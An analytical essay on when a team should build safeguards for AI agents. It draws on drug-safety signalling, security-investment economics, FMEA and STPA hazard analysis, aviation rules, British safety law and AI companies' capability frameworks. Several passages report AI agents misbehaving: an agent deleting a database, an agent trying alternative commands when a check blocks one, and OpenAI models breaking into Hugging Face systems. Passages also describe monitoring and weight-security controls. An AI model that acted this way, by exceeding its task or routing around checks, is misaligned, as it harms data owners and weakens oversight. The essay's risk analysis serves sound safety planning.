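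Three reports are enough partly because a signal leads only to a review. Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70 per cent were known side effects, 13 per cent were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17 per cent, or about 80, needed further evaluation. A team running agents could similarly require much more evidence to spend $100,000 than to spend an afternoon investigating.

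Researchers still use the criteria. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a study from December 2025, applied all three and also required the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval to lie above 1. But the rule can miss some harms. A drug that makes a common condition 50 per cent more likely may never reach a ratio of 2, however many people it harms. The ratio can also miss a side effect shared by a whole class of drugs if most of the comparison reports come from that class. Similarly, a failure shared by all coding agents would look normal in a comparison between them.

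The reports are also unreliable. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review published in October 2026, says that under-reporting is substantial, that media attention affects what people report, and that the number of patients taking a drug is generally unknown. Single cases are also hard to attribute. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide that the review cites, investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug judged that the treatment had caused five deaths. Three of the five patients had been taking a placebo. Similarly, published accounts of agent failures may describe dozens of deletions, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without the number of runs.

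Regulators investigate the worst outcomes without waiting for three cases. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of "designated medical events", which are serious in themselves and often caused by medicines. Under its guideline, reviewers should look at reports of these events regardless of the statistics, because the prior probability that a drug is responsible is high. In the formula, both the loss and the prior are large, so the required count is lower. The agency also recommends a lower count for children, because there are fewer reports about them. A team could keep a similar list, with the loss of production data at the top, and investigate every case of an event on it.

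### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the team will keep running the system that produced the record. Replacing the model inside an agent breaks that assumption, even if the agent's tools, credentials and instructions stay the same. The new model may make fewer mistakes, or different ones, or people may trust it with riskier work. Both the clean runs and the failures in the old record are then weaker evidence of how safe the agent is.

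Littlewood and Strigini point out that a past record supports a forecast only if the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones, and that software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two products are. Even a perfect record with similar products supports only modest confidence. If a team starts with no opinion and then sees n upgrades out of n go well, its expected chance that the next will go well is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good upgrades, the chance of trouble with the ninth is still one in ten. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that every upgrade carries the same risk.

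A simple way to allow for the change is to give the old record a weight, w, between 0 and 1. The estimated failure rate becomes (a + wn)/(b + wt). Suppose the team has gone three years without a failure, uses the prior from the first example and could lose $500,000 per failure. At full weight, the estimate is one failure in ten years, and the $100,000 check isn't worth building unless a failure costs more than $625,000. That threshold falls to about $437,500 at half weight and $250,000 at zero weight. At either of these lower weights, the team should build the check on the day it changes the model, even though nothing has gone wrong. The team has to choose the weight by judgement.

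Even a small change to an agent can weaken the evidence from its past record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software less reliable, and that only a long run without trouble can show that a repair has worked. They report that engineers on some large systems eventually reached a point where the next fix was as likely to do harm as good. Moving an agent to a new setting also weakens the evidence, because the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

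When the team changes models, it still knows which databases the agent's credentials can reach and how much harm losing each one would do. But it has to estimate again how often the agent makes mistakes, and frequent upgrades may leave too little time for that. A team that changes models every three months gets about 13,000 runs from each model. Even if none of those runs fails, the upper bound never falls below about 12 failures a year.

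## Models in which waiting is the better policy

Most teams can run the agent for a while, see what goes wrong and then decide whether to build the tool. The threshold formula leaves out this choice. Economists use "option value" to mean how much more a decision is worth to someone who can postpone it than to someone who must make it now or never. Option value is never negative, because someone who can wait can also act at once. It is positive when they expect to learn something that could change their mind and cannot recover the money once it is spent.

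### The wait-and-see argument

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied this idea to security budgets in a 2003 paper that recommended a "wait-and-see approach". *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) restates its main example. A company can pay a nonrefundable $1 million to hire security consultants for the rest of the budget year. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability. After one month the company will know which figure is right.

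If the company hires the consultants now, it can expect to save $1.44 million over the year, or $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month, it will hire them only if the losses turn out to be high. Eleven months of savings would then come to $1.2 million after the fee, and an even chance of that is worth $600,000, which is $160,000 more than hiring now. By waiting, the company gives up an even chance of saving $200,000 in the first month, but it avoids an even chance of paying $1 million to prevent only $480,000 of losses.

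The result depends on how quickly the company learns the truth. If that took three months, waiting would be worth $400,000, and the company should hire the consultants at once. The result also assumes that no large loss occurs during the wait. If the month of waiting added a 5 per cent chance of a $4 million loss that the consultants would have prevented, the expected cost of $200,000 would exceed the advantage of waiting.

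The company can also learn from other companies' losses. In the 2015 version, it joins a group whose members share reports of their breaches, and these reports predict with 85 per cent accuracy whether its own losses will be high or low. If the reports point to high losses, it hires the consultants immediately, and otherwise waits out the month. This plan is worth $646,000 on average, $46,000 more than always waiting. If the reports were less than about 72 per cent accurate, the company should ignore them and wait. Gordon and colleagues concede that the example is hypothetical, and they expect the best information to come from similar firms in the same industry. For the team with the deleted staging database, that would mean companies whose agents have similar tools and permissions.

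Companies often put off security spending until after a breach. Gordon and colleagues give the example of the American retailer Target, which discovered a major breach in December 2013 and then told investors it would "accelerate a previously planned investment of approximately $100 million" in chip-enabled cards and readers. This is evidence that firms wait, but not that waiting served Target well.

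Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, told a congressional subcommittee that the value of security is hard to estimate because a company never observes the losses it has prevented, and that waiting partly solves this problem. Tatsumi and Goto (2010), in *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment*, let the threat change over time. In their model, a growing threat leads the firm to invest later but spend more when it does. More efficient defences lead it to invest earlier. The result about growing threats is surprising, but it fits option models generally, in which an opportunity that is gaining value can be worth holding for longer. Delaying as the threat grows would be bad advice for a team whose agent could do irreparable damage before the planned investment date.

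### The iterated weakest link

The company in the consultants example doubts only whether the purchase is worth the money, but a team running agents may not even know which safeguard to buy. Böhme and Moore (2010) built a model of this problem and called it the iterated weakest link.

A defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns a 5 per cent return. There are 25 ways to attack it, each with its own defence, and the defender knows the price of every defence. In each round the defender chooses which defences to have. The attacker then picks the cheapest attack still open and carries it out if it is profitable, which costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on up to $39,000. These estimates have random errors, whose size is given by σ, and only the attacker knows the true costs. When σ is above zero, the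 defender may rank the attacks in the wrong order and leave open one that is cheaper than expected.

Böhme and Moore compare a defender that must choose all its defences at the start with one that can add more after seeing an attack. In the table, "return" means the return on security spending.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-off plan:** defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
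| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Adaptive plan:** defences at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, both defenders buy 11 defences and suffer no attacks. That number makes sense if the attacker gains the $25,000 that the defender loses, because 11 defences block every attack that costs up to $25,000, and any remaining attack would lose the attacker money.

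At moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), the one-off planner buys a twelfth defence as a margin for error. The adaptive defender starts with only nine and learns from attacks where it is still vulnerable. It suffers more attacks, which raise its average loss from $600 to about $1,500 a round. But it buys fewer defences that turn out to be unnecessary, and its return on spending is 52.8 per cent instead of 31.2 per cent.

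The difference is much larger at σ = 4. The one-off planner is so unsure which attacks are cheap that it buys no defences, and the attacker strikes in every round. Buying a dozen defences would help little, because a single cheap attack left open makes the rest useless. The adaptive defender can block that attack after it first occurs, so starting with seven defences is worthwhile. It suffers attacks in 15.7 per cent of rounds and earns a 35.2 per cent return on its spending.

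The model therefore does not justify a team waiting until something breaks before it builds anything. The adaptive defender starts with at least three defences in every case, and at moderate uncertainty it starts with three-quarters of what the one-off planner buys. It postpones the least certain part, which for the team is the choice of commands to block.

Böhme and Moore also added sunk costs, so the defender pays much of the price of a defence up front and cannot get it back. In the consultants example, a sunk fee is the reason to wait, but here, at moderate uncertainty, sunk costs make the adaptive defender buy more at the start. This may be because a defence with a large initial cost needs many rounds to pay for itself, so a defender who is likely to need it anyway does better to buy it early.

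Their real-world case is card fraud in Britain. When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, they correctly predicted that fraud in shops and with stolen cards inside the country would fall, but they did not foresee how quickly fraudsters would adapt. Criminals kept cloning British cards but withdrew the cash from foreign machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud on purchases made without the card present rose far above the banks' forecasts. Many banks then began issuing readers that check PINs for online transactions.

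The case fits the model in that the attackers moved to the next weakest link and the banks followed them. It does not show that the banks were right to wait, since nobody knows what earlier protection of online payments would have cost or saved. The thieves were also looking for the easiest way in, whereas an agent that deletes a database by accident is not, so blocking one kind of mistake need not make another more common. The analogy is closer when an agent is trying to finish a task. If a check blocks one command, the agent may try another that does the same thing, and the team will have to respond to each new route as the banks did.

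### Learning from every attack

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, prove that a defender who only reacts can do almost as well as one who planned ahead with complete knowledge. They represent a system as a graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each line between points, called an edge, is a step the attacker can take. An attack is a path along these edges, and the attacker collects a reward at each point it reaches. The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges. Money spent on an edge raises the attacker's cost of using it, but by less if the edge has a large attack surface, meaning that it is hard to defend.

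The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the graph. After each attack it sees which edges the attacker used, and it divides its budget again among all the edges it has ever seen used. The share for each edge is proportional to

(1/β)^(n/w),

where n is the number of past attacks that used the edge, w is its attack surface and β is a number between 0 and 1. A β near 0 sends almost the whole budget to the path of the latest attack, and a β near 1 hardly moves it. Barth and colleagues give a formula in which β rises towards 1 as attacks accumulate. Suppose a defender has seen four attacks, three through one edge and one through another, and both edges have an attack surface of 1. The formula sets β at about 0.66, so 70 per cent of the budget goes to the first edge and 30 per cent to the second. Edges that no attacker has used get nothing.

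Their first theorem concerns the attacker's average profit. It compares the profit against this defender with the profit against the best fixed defence, which a planner could choose only by knowing the whole system and every attack to come. After T attacks on a system with E edges, the reactive defender's disadvantage is at most

B√(log E / 2T) + B(log E + m) / T,

where B is the defence budget and m is the average of 1/w over the edges. This holds for any attacker, including one who knows the defender's strategy or behaves irrationally. As T grows, the disadvantage shrinks towards zero.

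How fast the bound shrinks matters for agents. In a system with 25 edges, each with an attack surface of 1, the bound is 82 per cent of the budget after 10 attacks, 17 per cent after 100 and 4 per cent after 1,000. A second theorem, about the attacker's return on its own spending, requires even more attacks. If the same system has a single way in, it takes about 1,090 attacks before the theorem guarantees that the attacker's return is at most double what the best fixed defence would allow, and about 33,000 before it guarantees that the return is at most 10 per cent higher. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real defender might learn much faster. Still, a bank sees that many fraud attempts in a short time, while a team whose agent deletes a database every ten weeks would need 19 years to see 100 deletions.

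Reacting can also beat planning when an attacker wants only one of many equally exposed targets and the planner cannot tell which. The planner has to spread its budget evenly, which leaves the real target weakly defended, while a reactive defender learns the target from the attacks. Barth and colleagues give the example of a software company that finds five equally severe flaws in a product. A planner would put equal effort into all five, but a reactive defender might put more into the one that attackers are using.

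They sharply distinguish this strategy from fixing bugs one at a time. They advise security chiefs to "avoid overreacting to the most recent attack" and to consider all earlier attacks, giving less weight to older ones. A team that put its whole $100,000 into screening database scripts after one deletion by such a script would be making this mistake. A one-line fix after every mistake avoids the problem because it leaves almost the whole budget for other risks.

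### How well agents fit the assumptions

All three models assume that the defender can survive each loss. In Böhme and Moore's model, an attack costs 2.5 per cent of the value of a $1 million asset. At σ = 1, the adaptive defender suffers an attack in an extra 3.7 per cent of rounds, which costs it an average of about $925 a round. If each attack destroyed the asset, the same choices would cost an extra $37,000 a round, out of the $50,000 that the asset earns. Barth and colleagues state the survival condition explicitly, and say that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to apply what was learned.

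A staging database with a good backup meets this condition, but a production database without one does not. The same agent can threaten both, so the team can't choose one policy for the whole agent. The team can, however, change which failures meet the condition. If engineers can restore the production database from a copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach, losing the database becomes expensive but recoverable, and waiting to see which commands cause trouble becomes much more reasonable.

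Barth and colleagues also require a liquid budget, meaning that the defender can shift resources at no cost before the next attack, as when a manager moves staff from firewall rules to database access controls. An agent's permissions are nearly as liquid, because an engineer can withdraw a credential in minutes. Withdrawing it also closes the attack path, whereas a defence in their model only makes an attack more expensive. The $100,000 check on shell commands is much less liquid, because it takes eight weeks to build and the team cannot turn the finished check back into money for something else.

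Waiting also works only if the defender sees the failures. The company in the consultants example learns its true losses after a month, and the reactive defender sees the full path of every attack. That defender spends nothing on edges it has never seen used, so a path stays undefended if attacks on it go unnoticed. Somebody will notice a missing staging database, but an agent might change a few customer records wrongly, or copy a password into a shared file, for months before anyone finds out. A team that waits without a log still suffers failures but learns little from them. Barth and colleagues therefore begin their practical advice with monitoring tools.

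### Losses that fall on other people

Böhme and Moore point out that their model counts only the defender's own costs. A strategy that is best for the defender may still be bad for everyone else, and they say governments might need to step in. Gordon similarly told Congress that a firm securing its network pays the whole cost, while some of the benefit goes to other users of the internet.

Who bears the loss can change the answer even for a single team. With the figures used earlier for the threshold formula, a failure that costs $200,000 justifies the check after one occurrence. If customers bear $180,000 of that and cannot recover it from the team, the team's own loss is $20,000, and by the formula it should wait for nine occurrences.

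Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated an economy of defenders who reason this way about ransomware. The simulation starts with 5,000 companies, 50 criminal groups that each target 100 companies a round, and 200 insurers. Many of the starting values come from industry data. A company that spends 1 per cent of its wealth on security, roughly the real-world average, has a 28 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and further spending helps less and less. Each round, every company chooses to invest in security, buy insurance or do neither, depending on which minimises its expected loss.

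The companies lost everything in all 100 runs. Most of them did neither in most rounds, so the average chance of stopping an attack fell almost to zero early on. The criminals started with little money, grew rich by attacking weak victims, and used the proceeds to attack strong ones. The companies increased their security spending too late to stop them.

The researchers then required every company to spend a minimum share of its wealth on security each round. With a 1 per cent minimum, the companies still lost everything, though most of the money went on security instead of ransoms. With a 2 per cent minimum, they kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total. The average chance of stopping an attack passed 70 per cent within about ten rounds, before the criminals could build up funds, and the attacks stopped. Minimums of 3 to 5 per cent also stopped the attacks,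 but the companies spent more than they needed to. Requiring insurance made almost no difference.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that the companies' problem is a lack of coordination, because even perfect individual decisions led to ruin. But those decisions were perfect only in the sense that each company looked one round ahead and estimated its risk from the share of companies that had paid ransoms in the previous round. This is close to the short-sighted reaction that Barth and colleagues warn against, and companies that planned further ahead might have invested sooner without a rule. The model also leaves out economic growth. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let companies' wealth grow by 1 per cent or more a round, growth outpaced the ransoms even though spending on security collapsed. They do not claim that the model is realistic, and the 2 per cent figure is not a recommendation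 for any real budget.

One victim's losses can fund the next attack in only some cases involving agents. If an outsider hijacks an agent to steal money or credentials, the proceeds can help him attack another company, so a common minimum standard could protect everyone. But an agent that deletes its owner's data by mistake doesn't give anyone the means to cause another deletion, so the case for a minimum standard has to rest on the customers who lose their records.

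### Irreversible spending and irreversible harm

Option value began as an argument for protecting wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) considered irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. The owner can develop the land now, which leaves her no later choice, or wait and decide when she knows what each use is worth.

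Suppose the developed site will be worth $6 million in the second period, and the same land left wild will be worth either nothing or $10 million, with equal probability. An owner who plans on averages compares $6 million with $5 million and builds. An owner who waits will build only if the wild land turns out to be worthless, so she can expect the average of $6 million and $10 million, which is $8 million. Waiting is worth $2 million to her, and she should build now only if the first period's use of the site would earn more than that. In general, the average of the better outcomes is at least as large as the better of the averages:

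E[max(develop, preserve)] ≥ max(E[develop], E[preserve]).

Fisher shows that this is formally the same as the option to postpone an ordinary investment, such as a factory. The same mathematics therefore supports delaying payment for a safeguard and delaying an action that could cause permanent damage. The OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that one decision can involve both irreversible spending and irreversible damage. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* presents a model of pollution in which irreversible spending on policy favours acting later and allowing more pollution, while irreversible damage favours acting sooner. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the effect of irreversible spending is often larger. He reconsiders that result for damage with a tipping point, which resembles the loss of a database more than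 slowly accumulating pollution does.

The team can roughly estimate what waiting would save and what it would risk. Suppose there is an even chance that the team will learn from ten weeks of logs that the $100,000 check is unnecessary. Waiting then saves $50,000 on average, but it leaves the production database, worth $2 million, without the check for another ten weeks. The expected loss equals the expected saving if the chance of losing the database in that time is 2.5 per cent, or about 13 per cent a year. If the engineers are right that the risk is 1 per cent a year, the delay adds only about $4,000 in expected losses, and the team should wait. However, ten weeks without a loss is far too short a record to confirm the engineers' estimate.

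They may not have to settle the question. Giving the agent credentials that can destroy production data corresponds to building on wild land. The comparison is imperfect, because the team can withdraw credentials and the owner cannot restore a wilderness, but withdrawing them helps only before an accident. If the team withholds those credentials while it collects its logs, it keeps the $100,000 and the agent cannot destroy the data. If it grants them and postpones the check, it also keeps the money but takes the risk that Arrow, Fisher and Henry give a reason to delay.

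A team that keeps its agent out of production learns less about how the agent behaves there. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the owner would learn about the future whether or not she developed the land. Read-only credentials would give the team some of the information it would otherwise miss, because it could log every deletion the agent attempts while the database blocks it.

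## How a safeguard is justified before any failure

The team in the running example has never lost its production database, so it has no such failures to count. In such cases, safety engineers analyse the system itself instead of its operating record, which they can do before it has ever run.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In an FMEA, engineers write down how each part of a system could fail, what would happen next and which controls already exist. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A 10 for detection means that the existing controls would almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The following example table uses invented ratings.

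| Failure | Effect | S | O | D | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the staging database | An afternoon's work lost | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Agent deletes the production database | Customer records lost for good | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Staging backup stops working | Next deletion costs weeks | 5 | 3 | 8 | 120 |
| Agent edits a few customer records wrongly | Errors spread for months | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |

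Only the staging deletion has happened, as far as anyone knows, and it has the lowest score. Wrongly edited records have the highest score, and the $100,000 check would probably miss them because an ordinary edit doesn't look destructive. A script that compares each night's changes with the agent's assigned tasks might catch many of them, and would take a week to build. A monthly test of the backup would take even less work.

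The table also shows a well-known weakness of the method. Losing the production database would cost 400 times as much as losing the staging one, yet their scores are nearly the same. The ratings are only rankings, so a 10 does not mean twice as bad as a 5. Multiplying them also lets easy detection offset severity, even though detecting the loss of customer records immediately does not restore them. Many companies therefore review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number.

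A more important limitation for agents is that FMEA is designed to find parts that break, usually one at a time. No part broke when the agent deleted the staging database. The agent's credentials worked, the command was valid and the database executed it.

### STPA and unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. It is based on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed in the early 2000s. Engineers using STPA describe a system as controllers, human or automatic, that send commands to whatever they control and receive feedback about it. They first list the losses that the owner will not accept, then diagram the commands and feedback, and then ask when each command would be unsafe.

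Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that there are only four types of unsafe control action. Here they are for the agent's command to delete a database.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The agent leaves a test copy of customer records online |
| It gives an incorrect or inadequate command | The agent deletes a database that customers are using |
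| It gives the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old database before copying it to the new one |
| It stops the command too soon or continues it too long | A clean-up of old test databases runs on into current ones |

Each example becomes a safety requirement, such as "the agent must not delete a database that customers are using". The engineers then look for ways the system could violate it. The controller might decide wrongly or act on false or missing feedback. Its command might never arrive, or the thing it controls might malfunction.

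For this team, false feedback may be the most useful possibility to examine. Suppose a configuration file labels the production database "staging", and the agent deletes it because its instructions seem to allow this. The $100,000 check would hold the command for approval, but the engineer would see the same label and approve it. A short program that queries the database for its identity before any deletion would prevent this, and someone could probably write it in a day. FMEA might also have found the wrong label, but only if someone had thought of the configuration file as a part that could fail.

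### What Google found

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have used STPA on some of the company's most complex systems. They traditionally work with error budgets, which allow a service a small amount of failure before the engineers must act. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that error budgets suit many web services but don't suit privacy breaches or data loss, for which the budget is zero. Google also learns from reviews of past outages, but it has fewer reviews to learn from as its engineers get better at preventing outages.

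Their main example is the quota rightsizer. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and the rightsizer lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less. Lowering it below what the service needs would be an unsafe control action. The engineers had put a lot of work into the rightsizer's own calculations. They understood less well how it got the usage figure for each service, which involved several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would work exactly as designed and leave the service without enough resources.

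In 2021 this happened to a critical part of Google's infrastructure. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice of it. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage. A team that makes its agent wait a day before deleting anything would likewise get little from the delay if no engineer were told about the pending deletion.

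Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took engineer-weeks and that together the analyses uncovered hundreds of scenarios, with a wide range of possible effects. Google handled these with quick fixes and longer engineering projects. At $100 an hour, three engineer-weeks would cost the team $12,000, about an eighth of the price of the check.

In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers explain that STPA can reveal design flaws before anyone writes code, and that Google is adapting it to make it more practical for commercial software. Google also lists talks on using STPA at Google Maps. At an MIT workshop in March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus had participants apply STPA to how engineers respond to outages (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

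These accounts come from people who use or teach the method. They include no comparison with similar systems analysed another way, and no estimate of how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage. The rightsizer case is also easier to explain after the outage than it would have been to identify beforehand. Still, the method found hundreds of problems with a few weeks' work per system, which is worthwhile if even a small fraction were serious.

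STPA limits the search for hazards by starting from losses and commands. This addresses the objection that imagined hazards are endless, which is why Husain and Shankar tell developers to write checks for errors they have discovered. If the agent has six commands that could cause an unacceptable loss, the team has 24 combinations of command and type to consider. Those combinations may produce hundreds of scenarios, but a single change can block a whole group of them. Taking away the agent's production credentials stops every accident that depends on them, including those that nobody imagined. The team still needs the log because it can overlook a loss or a command in the analysis.

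### Limits that depend on severity

Civil aviation regulators decide which hazards need the most work by setting stricter limits on failures with worse effects. The table combines AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on aircraft systems, with DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
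| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| Major | Much more work, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |

The limit for catastrophic failures comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours from all systems combined. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

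Butler and Finelli showed that no manufacturer can confirm a figure of one in a billion by testing. For hardware, engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. For software, they don't calculate a probability. Instead, the severity of a possible failure determines how many objectives the developers must meet before the first flight, such as tracing code to requirements and showing how thoroughly they have tested it. This approach depends on rating severity correctly, and Boeing had rated a false activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic.

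Regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The team could apply this rule without estimating any probabilities, by making sure that no single command, credential or approval is enough to destroy the customer records.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law uses a general standard instead of a table. Employers must reduce risks to people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the usual reading of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road fell on him. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk alone only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must show that it is. Asquith added that the owner must make this calculation before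 an accident, so a lack of previous accidents does not excuse skipping it.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no fixed formula for deciding when a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis refers to figures from a 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to those figures, costs might reasonably reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times the benefits for high risks to the public.

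The duty protects people, not databases, but the team could use the same reasoning. If the chance of losing the production database is 1 per cent a year, a check that prevents 80 per cent of such losses saves an expected $32,000 over two years. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore reject the $100,000 check. The check would still narrowly fail with a factor of three, but a factor of ten would justify spending up to $320,000. In the threshold formula, the factor multiplies the loss, so when a failure costs $60,000, a factor of three lowers the number of failures required from three to one.

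The order in which the team considers its options also matters. If the team first narrows the credentials, and two days' work on that cuts the risk by 90%, the check would save only $3,200. It would cost more than 30 times its benefit, which is grossly disproportionate by almost any standard.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to favouring precaution. He argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because precautions create risks too, and that people overlook this because they notice only some dangers. A safety check on an AI agent could crash and halt the agent's work, as CrowdStrike's security software did to its customers. Frequent approval requests might also lead engineers to run urgent commands by hand from their own accounts, which can delete more than the agent can.

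The team can answer this objection by including these risks in the analysis. The check is a controller, so the team can ask when holding a command would be unsafe, for example when the agent is trying to stop a faulty program that is corrupting records. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His objection is stronger against applying a factor of ten to recoverable losses, because the team might prevent more harm by spending the money elsewhere.

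### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies face an extreme version of the counting problem because they cannot wait for someone to build a biological weapon with a model's help before deciding whether that model needs safeguards. Several have therefore adopted capability thresholds, which trigger a safeguard when a model can do something dangerous, even if no one has used it to cause harm.

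Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied the higher levels to what a model could do. ASL-3 mainly concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. The policy required the higher level unless Anthropic could show that a model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold. Anthropic therefore had the burden of justifying leaving the safeguard out, much as the mine owner did under Asquith's approach.

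Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the safeguards the company switched on. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise dangerous material, monitored users' questions and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of weapons information. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that stealing the weights, which are very large, would take time. The safeguards used a moderate amount of extra computing and wrongly blocked some questions.

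Anthropic acted early partly because safeguards take time to build. It was already building the deployment safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it used them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company prepared for the standard although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it. If Anthropic had waited until it was sure whether Opus 4 needed the standard, it might never have acted. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

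Anthropic considered the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards reasonable. Nobody knows whether they have prevented an attack, so the case for them still rests on how much harm an attack could do and on the safeguards' modest cost.

OpenAI took a comparable step with its model Astra in August 2026. The company's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, the Critical level includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

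On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with the model where the work did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further testing, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have continued the work under weaker security for another 25 days.

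The Astra case is only partly precautionary. Before the announcement, other OpenAI models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, names the incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the incident. Before that, it had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

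That post also shows what the safeguards required. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while the company gathered more evidence from smaller ones. Automated monitors now examine the models' activity, and staff are expected to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the team's agent cost $5 a run, monitoring at the same percentage would cost $52,000 a year, somewhat more than the $43,000 the team might spend on approvals.

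### What the companies' frameworks require now

Both companies have since moved away from fixed lists. Anthropic found it too rigid to specify controls for models that did not exist yet. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets out the argument that a developer should be able to make at each threshold. For models with wide access to sensitive systems, for example, the developer should have a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

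The policy separates these recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic plans to do alone. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. The company now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures. It also keeps the option of pausing in other cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

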